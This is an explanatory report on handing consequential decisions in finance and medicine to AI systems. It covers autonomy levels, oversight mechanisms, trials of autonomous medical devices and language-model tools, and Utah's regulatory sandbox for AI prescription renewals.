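# From advice to action: handing consequential decisions in finance and medicine to AI

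## What changes when an AI acts instead of advising?

Banks, insurers and hospitals have used artificial intelligence (AI) for many years, mostly to inform people's decisions. A program scored a loan applicant or marked a shadow on a scan, and an employee or a doctor decided what to do. Companies now let some AI systems decide and act, for example by paying a bill, moving savings between accounts or renewing a prescription without a person approving each action.

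An AI has an *advisory role* when it recommends something and nothing happens until a person acts on the recommendation. It has an *executive role* when its output triggers a payment, prescription, trade or demand. The same software can have either role. If a model reads a patient's record and concludes that a drug should be continued, its role is advisory if the conclusion appears on a doctor's screen and executive if it goes straight to the pharmacy's computer.

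Much of the recent shift from advice to action comes from *AI agents*, systems that plan and carry out a task in several steps, using outside tools such as a payment service or a pharmacy network. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), usually known as the Mills Review, is an inquiry Sheldon Mills led for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. It reports that agents were effectively absent from industry surveys two years earlier, and that more than half of responding firms now run pilots or live deployments, most of them narrow and under human oversight. Two American investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, let customers connect their own agents to trade on set criteria. In medicine, pilots in Utah have let AI systems renew prescriptions and write a few new ones.

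When an AI advises, the person receiving its advice can catch an error before it takes effect. That person may have information the system lacks, such as that the patient fainted last week or that the flat stood empty all month. When the system acts, the error has already taken effect by the time anyone looks. Suppose a system goes wrong in one case in a hundred, and the person reading its recommendations catches nine errors in ten. One case in a thousand then ends badly. Without that person, one case in a hundred ends badly, even though the system's error rate is the same.

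That tenfold difference depends entirely on the assumed catch rate. A doctor who signs whatever appears on the screen catches almost no errors, so her system is in effect executive. *Automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, tends to lower the catch rate.

Debt advisers told Mills that some clients had first asked a general-purpose AI service for help and received wrong information, and that the advisers then had to steer them back to a safer course. Bad advice can do damage, but these clients still had to act on it before it could cost them money. An AI system that acts on its own doesn't need the client to do anything, and it can repeat one mistake across thousands of accounts faster than people could have followed the same bad advice. Mills warns that at high levels of autonomy, consumers may suffer harm before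 they know about it.

### Why delegate at all?

In medicine, the argument for letting AI act starts with the shortage of clinicians. Renewing a long-standing prescription takes a doctor only minutes, but there are many renewals, and a patient who cannot get one in time runs out of tablets. An AI that only drafts renewals saves some of those minutes, but every draft still waits for a clinician. The wait ends only if the AI issues the renewal itself, which is a real benefit but also removes the clinician who would have caught an error.

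Only about 9% of UK consumers take traditional financial advice in a year, according to Mills, and some £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. Just 30% of adults hold life or income protection insurance. Better information might help, but many people who know they could get a better savings rate still don't switch. Mills sees the main promise of agents as good outcomes that no longer depend on customers' constant attention. Software may also cost little enough to make it worthwhile to serve customers whose accounts are too small to pay for a human adviser's time. Speed matters most in work such as fraud screening, where a warning that waits for office hours may come too late. It is less certain that customers would benefit from the lower costs, and Mills allows that firms may keep the savings.

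UK adults are less willing to use an AI that acts on their finances than one that only advises them. In a survey of 5,026 UK adults that Yonder Consulting ran for the review in April 2026, 36% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that studied their accounts and made recommendations. This fell to 30% for an AI that acted but asked permission each time, and to 20% for one that acted alone on pre-set instructions or goals. For the AI that made recommendations, people who expected fewer mistakes outnumbered those who expected more by 20 percentage points, but for the autonomous version, those who expected more mistakes led by 13 points.

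### Five roles for the person

Several arrangements lie between pure advice and unattended action. Mills sorts them by the human's remaining role: *operator*, *collaborator*, *consultant*, *approver* or *observer*. He took these roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Autonomy in this sense is the developer's choice and is separate from the agent's ability. Even a very capable system has little autonomy if it must ask before every step.

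Two hypothetical errands show how advising differs from acting. A 60-year-old man has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for years and needs another three months' supply. His latest blood test shows that his kidneys are working less well and his potassium is rising, which lisinopril can make worse. He also has to pay his electricity bill, which is usually about £90 but is £900 this month because someone misread the meter. Renewing the prescription and paying the bill both look routine, but both would be mistakes.

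When the human is the *operator*, the AI is a tool that helps on request. The doctor asks for a summary of the record and decides about the drug herself. If the summary leaves out the blood test, she can still open the record. The man asks what a line on the bill means, then decides whether to pay it. A mistake wastes a few minutes, provided someone notices it.

An AI *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with a person. It might draft the renewal while the doctor reads the test results, or compare the bill with last year's while the man looks at the meter. The person can still overrule the AI and take over its part, so an error usually means redoing some work. The new danger is that a check doesn't get done because each leaves it to the other.

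Writers use the word *consultant* in conflicting senses. In his summary, Mills describes an AI that recommends while the human decides, which is plainly advisory. In his fuller account, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. This matches Feng and colleagues, who use the word for the human, whom the AI consults. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, points to a likely reason for the confusion: some scales name the user's role and others the machine's, so elsewhere "consultant" means an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' sense, the agent plans the renewal and asks the doctor for her views, and plans the payment and asks the man for his preferences. The doctor and the man may have no direct way to take over, though they can pause the work and request changes. The agent makes most of the decisions, and the human's influence depends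 largely on what it asks. If it asks which pharmacy the patient prefers but never mentions potassium, the doctor's knowledge does not enter the decision, and the wrong tablets go out even though she appears to have been involved.

An *approver* authorises key steps that the agent has prepared. The doctor sees a request to renew lisinopril at the usual dose, and the man sees a request to send £900 to his supplier. The man can spot the billing error in the request itself, but the doctor can't spot the medical error unless the agent has put the blood test next to the approve button. Both formally make the decision, yet one careless tap is enough to let the error through. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of this role, and point out that an agent held back only by a simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs no approval. The agent also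 still acts alone on some steps, because approvers usually see only those that someone has marked as consequential. If payments under £1,000 need no approval, the agent sends the £900 without anyone checking it.

As *observer*, the person monitors what the system has already done. The renewal reaches the pharmacy, the money leaves the account, and the doctor and the man can read about both in a log. The supplier will probably return the £900, though the man's rent payment may bounce in the meantime. But he may take the tablets for weeks before anyone reads the entry, and high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. Feng and colleagues give their observer no control except an emergency off-switch. Mills's observer has more control, since the system works within limits agreed in advance and people step in when it goes outside them. He expects few parts of financial services to become entirely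 autonomous.

Observing is also harder than it sounds. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who must do them. For example, a doctor who no longer handles ordinary prescription renewals would see mainly the unusual ones.

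### Older scales, and what one number hides

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how people might remotely supervise partly automatic underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten-level scale runs from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. At one of the middle levels, which has no counterpart among the five roles, the computer announces what it will do and gives the person a limited time to veto it. If a bank's customer is asleep, a payment that needs approval will not go through, but a payment that the customer has an hour to veto will. A system with a veto window is therefore executive by the definitions above, because it can act without the person's approval.

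Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale of automation with separate levels for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A standing order at a bank fully automates making a payment, but the customer still decides what to pay. A diagnostic program may do nearly all the analysis but play no part in treatment. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

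A single level is still a convenient label for an agent's authority. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which ranks the risks of agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But a single level is too coarse for deciding what to permit, because authority has at least five dimensions and an institution can widen each separately.

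An AI's authority to act can vary in the range of cases it covers, from lisinopril for stable adults to any blood-pressure drug for anyone, and in the size of the action, measured in pounds or months of tablets. Feng and colleagues make a related distinction between an agent's tools and its supervision. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unwatched has high autonomy and very little power to act.

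The size of an action doesn't determine how easily it can be undone. Mills expects firms to automate routine, easily reversed tasks first and to keep stronger controls on actions that are high in value or material to the customer. Finance has more easily reversed actions than medicine does. A bank can correct a transfer between a customer's own accounts the next morning, but nobody can take back a tablet that a patient has swallowed. Some financial actions are also hard to reverse, since money that reaches a fraudster may be gone within minutes.

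Another dimension is whether a person checks the action before, during or after it happens. The last is who can stop the system: the patient or customer, the clinician, the firm, or a regulator. In medicine, stopping a system can also harm patients. Switching off a faulty renewal service protects the man with rising potassium but may leave thousands of other patients without their tablets, unless someone has arranged for clinicians to take over.

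### The vocabulary of oversight

Mills argues that a firm that says a person remains "in the loop" must also decide what that person should do, what they see and when they can intervene.

*Prior approval* means that a person must approve each action before it takes effect. This keeps the protection of the advisory role but takes a person's time in every case. *Retrospective review* means that a person checks all actions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. It cannot protect the first patient affected by an error, but it may protect later ones. How many people the error affects before reviewers catch it depends on how soon they look and how large a sample they take.

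*Escalation* passes a case to a human decision-maker, and either the system or someone affected can start it. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent has to recognise that an action is consequential before it can ask for approval, and it may not do so reliably. Escalation by the system has the same weakness, since an agent that has overlooked the blood test has no reason to call the doctor. Escalation by a patient or customer works only if they know that something is wrong and can reach a person with the power to change it.

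A *mandate* is a recorded grant of authority that specifies what an agent may do, within what limits, and until when. Payment companies are building versions of it for agents that spend money. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a regulator temporarily relaxes named rules for a supervised trial.

A *hard limit* is a bound, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted drugs, that ordinary fixed code enforces and the AI cannot override. An instruction to the model never to spend more than £200 is not a hard limit, because the model has to interpret it and may get it wrong. A £200 cap in the payment software would stop the £900 bill whatever the model had concluded. The lisinopril renewal is harder to stop with a hard limit, because almost any list of common blood-pressure drugs would include lisinopril. A fixed rule that blocks renewal above a certain potassium level would stop it, provided that the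 laboratory result reaches the code that applies the rule.

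## What did medical machines have to prove before they could decide without a doctor?

A few medical machines made decisions without a doctor years before anyone proposed letting a language model prescribe. Each had one narrow job, such as setting an insulin dose or reading one kind of photograph, so its maker could specify in advance everything it might do and measure how often it did the wrong thing.

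### Insulin every five minutes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. The right dose changes with food, exercise, illness and sleep. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, while too much can leave a person unconscious within hours.

An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and a program that sets the dose. Control-IQ, from the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, takes a reading every five minutes and predicts the wearer's glucose half an hour ahead. It slows the background flow of insulin if the prediction is low, speeds it up if it is high, and stops it if it is below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Each new reading shows how the glucose has moved, and the program calculates again. Engineers call this a control loop, and this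 one is "hybrid" because the wearer still has to enter meals.

When the predicted level is above 180 mg/dL, the program can add an extra dose at most once an hour, set at 60% of what the pump's ordinary calculator would suggest and capped at 6 units. If a faulty sensor reads too high, the wearer gets some insulin he didn't need, but these limits keep him from getting it all at once, and later readings may reveal the mistake. The man with rising potassium had no such protection, because nothing measured the effect of his tablets until somebody ordered another blood test.

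In the main randomised trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brown and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 people with type 1 diabetes to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without it. Over six months, the share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood glucose. One Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, after a fault in the equipment carrying insulin from the pump into the body. The trial tested a system that acts rather than advises, and it measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, but six months is too short to show whether fewer of them lose their sight.

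The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, approved the first hybrid system in 2016 and authorised Control-IQ in 2019. In 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments, recommended hybrid systems for many people with type 1 diabetes.

Algorithms that only advise on insulin can also help. In a trial of people with type 2 diabetes, a University of Virginia program recommended a new dose each week. Its users' time in a safe blood sugar range rose from 54.1% to 75.3%, while that of people who monitored themselves rose from 50.2% to 55.3%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Algorithm That Recommends Insulin Dose Adjustments Shows Promise* (2026).

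### A diagnosis with two possible answers

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition known as diabetic retinopathy, and can blind people who don't get treatment in time. Finding it early usually takes an eye specialist. IDx-DR, which the FDA cleared in April 2018, moved the test to the primary care clinic, where a staff member photographs the retina and uploads the images. No specialist needs to look at them. If the software finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye professional, and otherwise it recommends returning in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

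A false negative can do much more harm than a needless referral. A specialist will soon correct the referral, but a patient whose disease was missed may not be examined again for a year.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes in primary care and judged its results against expert readings from a centre in Wisconsin. They set the passing marks beforehand. Sensitivity, the share of people with the eye disease whom the system detects, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears, had to exceed 82.5%. They reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. At those rates the system misses about 13 of every 100 people who have the disease and needlessly refers about 9 of every 100 who don't. The trial measured accuracy and did not follow patients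 to see whether fewer of them went blind.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. The software is not meant to detect any other disease, so it will not report signs of glaucoma in the same photograph. According to Digital Diagnostics' *Pivotal Trial Results Behind the FDA's First-Ever Clearance*, the product is still on the market as LumineticsCore, and Abràmoff, the trial's principal investigator, founded the company behind it.

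### Sedasys and DERM

Sedasys, a machine from Johnson & Johnson, gave patients propofol during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper gut. Propofol takes effect and wears off quickly, but too much of it can stop a patient breathing. The machine tracked oxygen, breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a handset. If the patient was slow to respond or their oxygen fell, the machine reduced or stopped the drug.

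Pambianco and colleagues (2011) randomised 1,000 patients to sedation with the Sedasys machine or the usual sedation and found less oxygen loss with the machine. The FDA nevertheless turned it down in 2010, before the trial was published, then approved it in 2013 for routine procedures in fairly healthy adults, on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in 2016 because few hospitals had bought it. It was meant to save the cost of an anaesthetist, but the FDA's condition still kept one close by. Anaesthetists' organisations had also opposed it, and many doctors preferred deeper sedation than it could provide.

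DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses pictures of moles and other skin lesions that clinic staff take with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *JAMA Network Open*, tested an early version on 514 patients at seven UK hospitals. When they set it to catch every melanoma, it also flagged roughly a third of the lesions that were not melanoma (a specificity of about 65%). Skin Analytics has since revised the software, so these figures do not apply to the current version.

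NHS hospitals at first had a dermatologist check the lesions that DERM classified as benign. Some later dropped this check, so DERM can now take their patients off the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist seeing the pictures. Missing a melanoma is worse than missing retinopathy, because melanoma can spread within months. In 2025 NICE conditionally allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence, including on black and brown skin, for which existing studies have few cases. IDx-DR, by contrast, had to pass its trial before it was allowed into use.

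### Where US law separates advice from a device

Some medical software never has to go through the FDA, because Congress removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

Software must meet four conditions to qualify:

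1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results in a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

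Potassium testing illustrates the difference between a signal and medical information. A program that calculates the potassium level from a chemical reaction in the laboratory is a device, but one that reads the result in the patient's record and suggests reconsidering lisinopril may not be. IDx-DR is a device because it analyses images, and Control-IQ is one because it analyses a stream of sensor readings.

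A language model that reads a doctor's notes and comments on them can easily satisfy the conditions about inputs. Whether it escapes regulation then depends mostly on independent review. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, which patients the data came from and how well the product performed. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected patient data. This is manageable for the maker of a risk calculator with six inputs, but much harder for the maker of a general model, who may not know which of its training data bear on a given answer.

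Independent review also takes time, so the FDA does not accept that software for critical, urgent decisions can meet this condition. Its guidance treats a program that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours as a device, but leaves alone one that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical.

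The legal test depends on what the software is meant to make possible. Its legal status therefore stays the same even if a doctor accepts every recommendation unread and the software in effect decides. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients is a device however well its recommendations are explained, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products. An AI that issued prescriptions itself could not use the exclusion either, because it would replace the professional's judgement.

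Federal law requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe prescription drugs, and the states decide who qualifies, so meeting the requirements of device law does not by itself allow an AI to prescribe. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI count as a practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the product. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and has not become law. It will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027. An earlier version lapsed at the end of a previous Congress.

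### Advice from a language model in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and usually work without a doctor. AI Consult, a tool in the clinics' record system, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes as the officer types. It returns comments, including a red alert for anything it classifies as wrong or harmful. The officer can ignore all the comments, so AI Consult is advisory.

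Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave 52 officers AI Consult and left 51 without it, then followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool and for 2.0% of the other 4,654. These raw figures are slightly misleading because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the likely range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

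An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), was more promising. It estimated that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. Three-quarters of the clinicians surveyed said the tool had improved their care substantially. The randomised trial also found better paperwork and plans. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they judged the diagnosis or the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

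The trial therefore did not detect a clear improvement in patients' health from the better plans. Few treatments failed in either group, Penda already audited its clinicians' work, and some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a Nairobi clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Even a catch this important to a family may barely change a two-week failure rate.

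The trial also suggests what could happen if the model acted without a clinician. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and the experts considered the officers' responses unjustified in 716. If AI Consult had acted alone, it would have carried out more good advice, but also the 42 bad recommendations. These numbers cover only alerts, so they don't measure the model's error rate across all patients.

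Six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital during the study, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues could not rule out rare harms, and they warn that detecting modest differences in events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. They also say that clinicians who rely on the tool may lose some of their skill.

### Drug changes in heart failure

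Patients with heart failure usually need several drugs, and a clinician has to raise the doses in steps while watching blood pressure, kidney function and potassium. Busy clinics often do this too slowly. *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization* (Navarese, Leader and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 60 newly diagnosed patients at a hospital in Hertfordshire, England. Half received usual care from doctors and nurses. Every two weeks, the other half saw staff with no medical training, who entered symptoms and test results into a system built on GPT-4. The system searched a library of heart-failure guidelines and recommended which drugs to start, increase or hold back.

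A cardiologist reviewed every recommendation remotely before anyone acted on it, and could change or reject it. The system was therefore still only advisory, even though no doctor was in the room. After 12 weeks, its patients were on better drug regimens, had lower levels of a blood marker of heart strain and had been admitted to hospital less often. Navarese and colleagues report no safety disagreements between the system and the clinicians.

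This result is more encouraging than the Kenyan one because patients' health improved on several measures. But the trial was small, everyone knew who had which treatment, and some or all of the benefit may have come from the visits every two weeks that were part of the treatment. The cardiologists had also written rules into the model's instructions, such as not starting or increasing certain drugs when potassium was high. They called these rules hard constraints, although they were only instructions to the model.

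### AMIE and the doctor's signature

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) asks patients directly about their symptoms by text chat, works through possible diagnoses and drafts a plan. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a restricted version in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. This version collects the patient's history but must not give any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. After the chat, it sends a doctor a structured note and a draft message for the patient. The doctor can edit them, approve them or arrange to speak to the patient. She can do this hours later, so she doesn't have to be available during the chat.

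Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Independent doctors rated the AI's histories and proposed plans above those of two comparison groups, one of early-career doctors and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The final decisions, made with the overseeing doctor's input, were also better. The ban on giving advice put the humans at some disadvantage by forcing them to work in an unfamiliar way, and Vedadi and colleagues accept that the study probably underestimates clinicians.

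Another AI program checked each reply for forbidden advice before the actor saw it. This check adds protection, but it relies on a model's judgement rather than fixed code. The doctor's approval offers firmer protection, provided she notices what the note leaves out. In one example from Vedadi and colleagues, the note left out that the patient might need hospital care.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then tried AMIE with 100 real patients of a Boston clinic before their urgent care appointments. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, as something to discuss with their clinician. A doctor watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if she saw a risk of harm, and corrected any errors with the patient straight afterwards. None of the doctors had to stop a conversation. The patient's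 own clinician received the transcript and made all the decisions.

Eight weeks later, the researchers compared AMIE's list of possible diagnoses with the diagnosis in the patient's chart. That diagnosis was on the list in 90% of cases and in the top three in 75%. Blinded reviewers found AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. AMIE's treatment plans went only to the researchers, so nobody tested them on patients. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether patients recovered better. It also excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems.

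Two papers in *Nature* in June 2026 tested harder work without putting any patient at risk. MIRA, an agent that orders tests and makes diagnoses inside a health record, worked through more than 500 past emergency cases in an isolated copy of a health record system, according to Nature Asia. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reports that MIRA's diagnoses were right in nearly 88% of cases, compared with 78% for a panel of physicians, and that AMIE at least matched 21 primary care doctors in 100 scenarios that ran over several visits. MIRA acted only within the simulation, and because the cases were in the past, choosing the wrong drug could not make a patient worse.

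Unlike a case file, a real user may leave out important information. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public written medical scenarios and let some of them consult a chatbot about what to do. The models did well when given the full scenario directly, but people who used them chose no better than people who relied on their usual methods. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji concludes that patients should not yet use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. Google and Included Health, a virtual care company, began a nationwide randomised study of Google's conversational AI. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the study as still under way.

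### ADVOCATE and an AI to watch the AI

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, combines a language model with the older kind of device, which follows fixed rules. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, but the company did not announce the clearance until June 2026, as hospitals were starting to use the app, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rule for changing them. The patient reports glucose readings by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, according to *The Weekly Inference*, published by the law firm Steptoe.

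UpDoc has more authority than any language-model system in the trials above, because no clinician approves each new dose. Yet the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks clinical studies as "Not applicable". UpDoc reached the market because it was similar enough to an existing insulin product, and because the company supplied software tests and evidence that patients and clinicians could use it safely. The FDA also agreed in advance to certain changes, including to the highest dose a clinician can set, as long as the dosing logic stays the same.

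UpDoc is now part of ADVOCATE, a more ambitious programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government funder of high-risk medical research. ARPA-H says it aims to develop AI agents that can write and change prescriptions for people with heart failure or a past heart attack, and recommend when a human should step in. Three companies are building the agents. Before an action takes effect, UpDoc's agent will check it against rules that clinicians have written. Atman Health is combining a conversational model with a decision engine, and Tempus AI is extending an existing patient app. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the four-year, $62.7 million programme.

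A team at Stanford University is building a second AI to supervise these agents. It will first filter out unusual behaviour, then apply fixed rules, and then pass difficult cases to a more thorough auditing agent that explains its verdict on each claim. Most cases should need only the first two steps. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, thinks the supervisor is the harder part to build, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. A supervisor can catch a dose that breaks a rule or contradicts the record. It will be less reliable when the record is wrong or incomplete, because both systems may then make the same mistake.

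The companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of winning their contracts, which means 2028 at the latest. The FDA has no established route for authorising such agents, so ARPA-H is working with it to create one while the teams build them. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, plans to run the agents first in "shadow mode", where they process real cases without affecting care, and then in randomised trials. EverGlade's *ARPA-H Launches ADVOCATE to Transform Cardiovascular Care with Agentic AI* also describes comparisons with usual care. If they go ahead, these studies would test the agents' actions and measure patient outcomes.

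### Devices and conversational systems compared

Regulators allowed some autonomous devices without proof that they improved patients' health. Control-IQ and Sedasys had randomised trials, but IDx-DR had to show only that it was accurate, and UpDoc needed no clinical study. The FDA authorised almost 1,400 AI devices over the period of one recent study, and nearly all had evidence only of accuracy or other indirect measures, according to epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026).

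The devices had to stay within narrow limits. IDx-DR can give only two answers about one disease, and a researcher can check both against an expert reading. UpDoc can misunderstand a patient, but it cannot prescribe a new drug or exceed the maximum dose the clinician set. A general conversational system may have to deal with problems as different as a rash, chest pain and a drug interaction, so good results on the complaints in a trial do not establish how it will handle others.

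Small trials also provide little evidence about rare but dangerous mistakes. If a system made one such mistake in every 1,000 conversations, there would be about a 90% chance that none occurred in a study of 100 patients. The perfect record reported by Brodeur and colleagues is therefore compatible with an error rate that would hurt many people in a national service.

General AI systems have matched or beaten clinicians on test cases and improved clinicians' plans in real clinics. In one small trial, patients did better when a cardiologist approved each recommendation. None of these trials let a general language model start or change treatment for real patients without a clinician's decision. In Utah, the company Doctronic has permission for its AI to renew prescriptions, but not to start or change them. It supported its case by comparing its AI with clinicians in 500 cases.

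## How did AI get authority to prescribe?

Doctronic, an American company with a free medical chatbot and a paid video service staffed by doctors, got its authority through a contract. In October 2025 it signed an agreement in which two Utah state agencies promised not to enforce certain licensing rules against it for 12 months. The renewal service went live that December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

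### A promise not to enforce

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox for companies whose AI products conflict with state rules. The Office can set a rule aside only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses and disciplines the state's doctors.

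Software that renews prescriptions on its own would ordinarily count as unlicensed practice in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all parties signed despite its title, leaves that rule in place. The Division instead agrees to take no action against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions, as long as the company follows the protocol in the contract. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the state doesn't enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws and the company provides safety and privacy protections in return.

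The Division also relaxed some telehealth duties, so Doctronic does not have to keep a medical record and make it available to each patient. Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, and the Division promised not to discipline that doctor for relying on the AI, as long as she only lends her name and has no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the licensing standards for professionals in these pilots are unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the clause in Doctronic's contract.

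The promise is otherwise limited. It covers only renewals, not Doctronic's other services, and patients can still sue. If the company breaks its obligations and cannot produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement becomes void and the Division can enforce its rules again. The Office can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

Utah cannot waive the federal laws on prescribing and medical devices. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that they would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic therefore depends on the restraint of both Utah and the FDA, but its contract binds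 only Utah.

### One renewal from start to finish

Suppose the 60-year-old man who takes lisinopril lives in Utah. His drug is on Doctronic's list, and he doesn't know that his potassium is rising.

He opens the company's renewal website. Before the chatbot discusses his prescription, it has to disclose that he is dealing with an AI, how Doctronic will use his data and where he can complain. He creates a free account, and an outside identity service checks who he is, so that he cannot collect several supplies under different names. Then he photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and compares the name with his verified identity. If it cannot read the details, it rejects the request and gives him an address for technical support.

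Doctronic next queries Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If the records show a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. This would catch the outdated dose if a patient photographed last year's bottle after his doctor had halved the dose.

The chatbot then takes a medical history. It confirms how the man takes lisinopril and why, and asks whether the drug is working, whether he has noticed side effects, what else he takes and what he is allergic to. It also asks about new illnesses and whether he has had the blood tests needed for lisinopril. The AI applies clinical guidelines to his answers and decides whether to approve the renewal or escalate it.

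When the AI approves a renewal, for 30, 60 or 90 days, it goes to the patient's chosen pharmacy with a label that identifies it as AI-generated. During the first phase of the pilot, a doctor must also approve each renewal before it is sent. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video. Medical Economics (2026) reported that each renewal costs $4 and that patients whose request the AI does not approve get a free video visit.

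The man can ask for a human doctor at any point. His pharmacist can send the renewal back to one of Doctronic's doctors. The system must escalate if information conflicts, the case is too complex or his condition suggests a complication from the drug.

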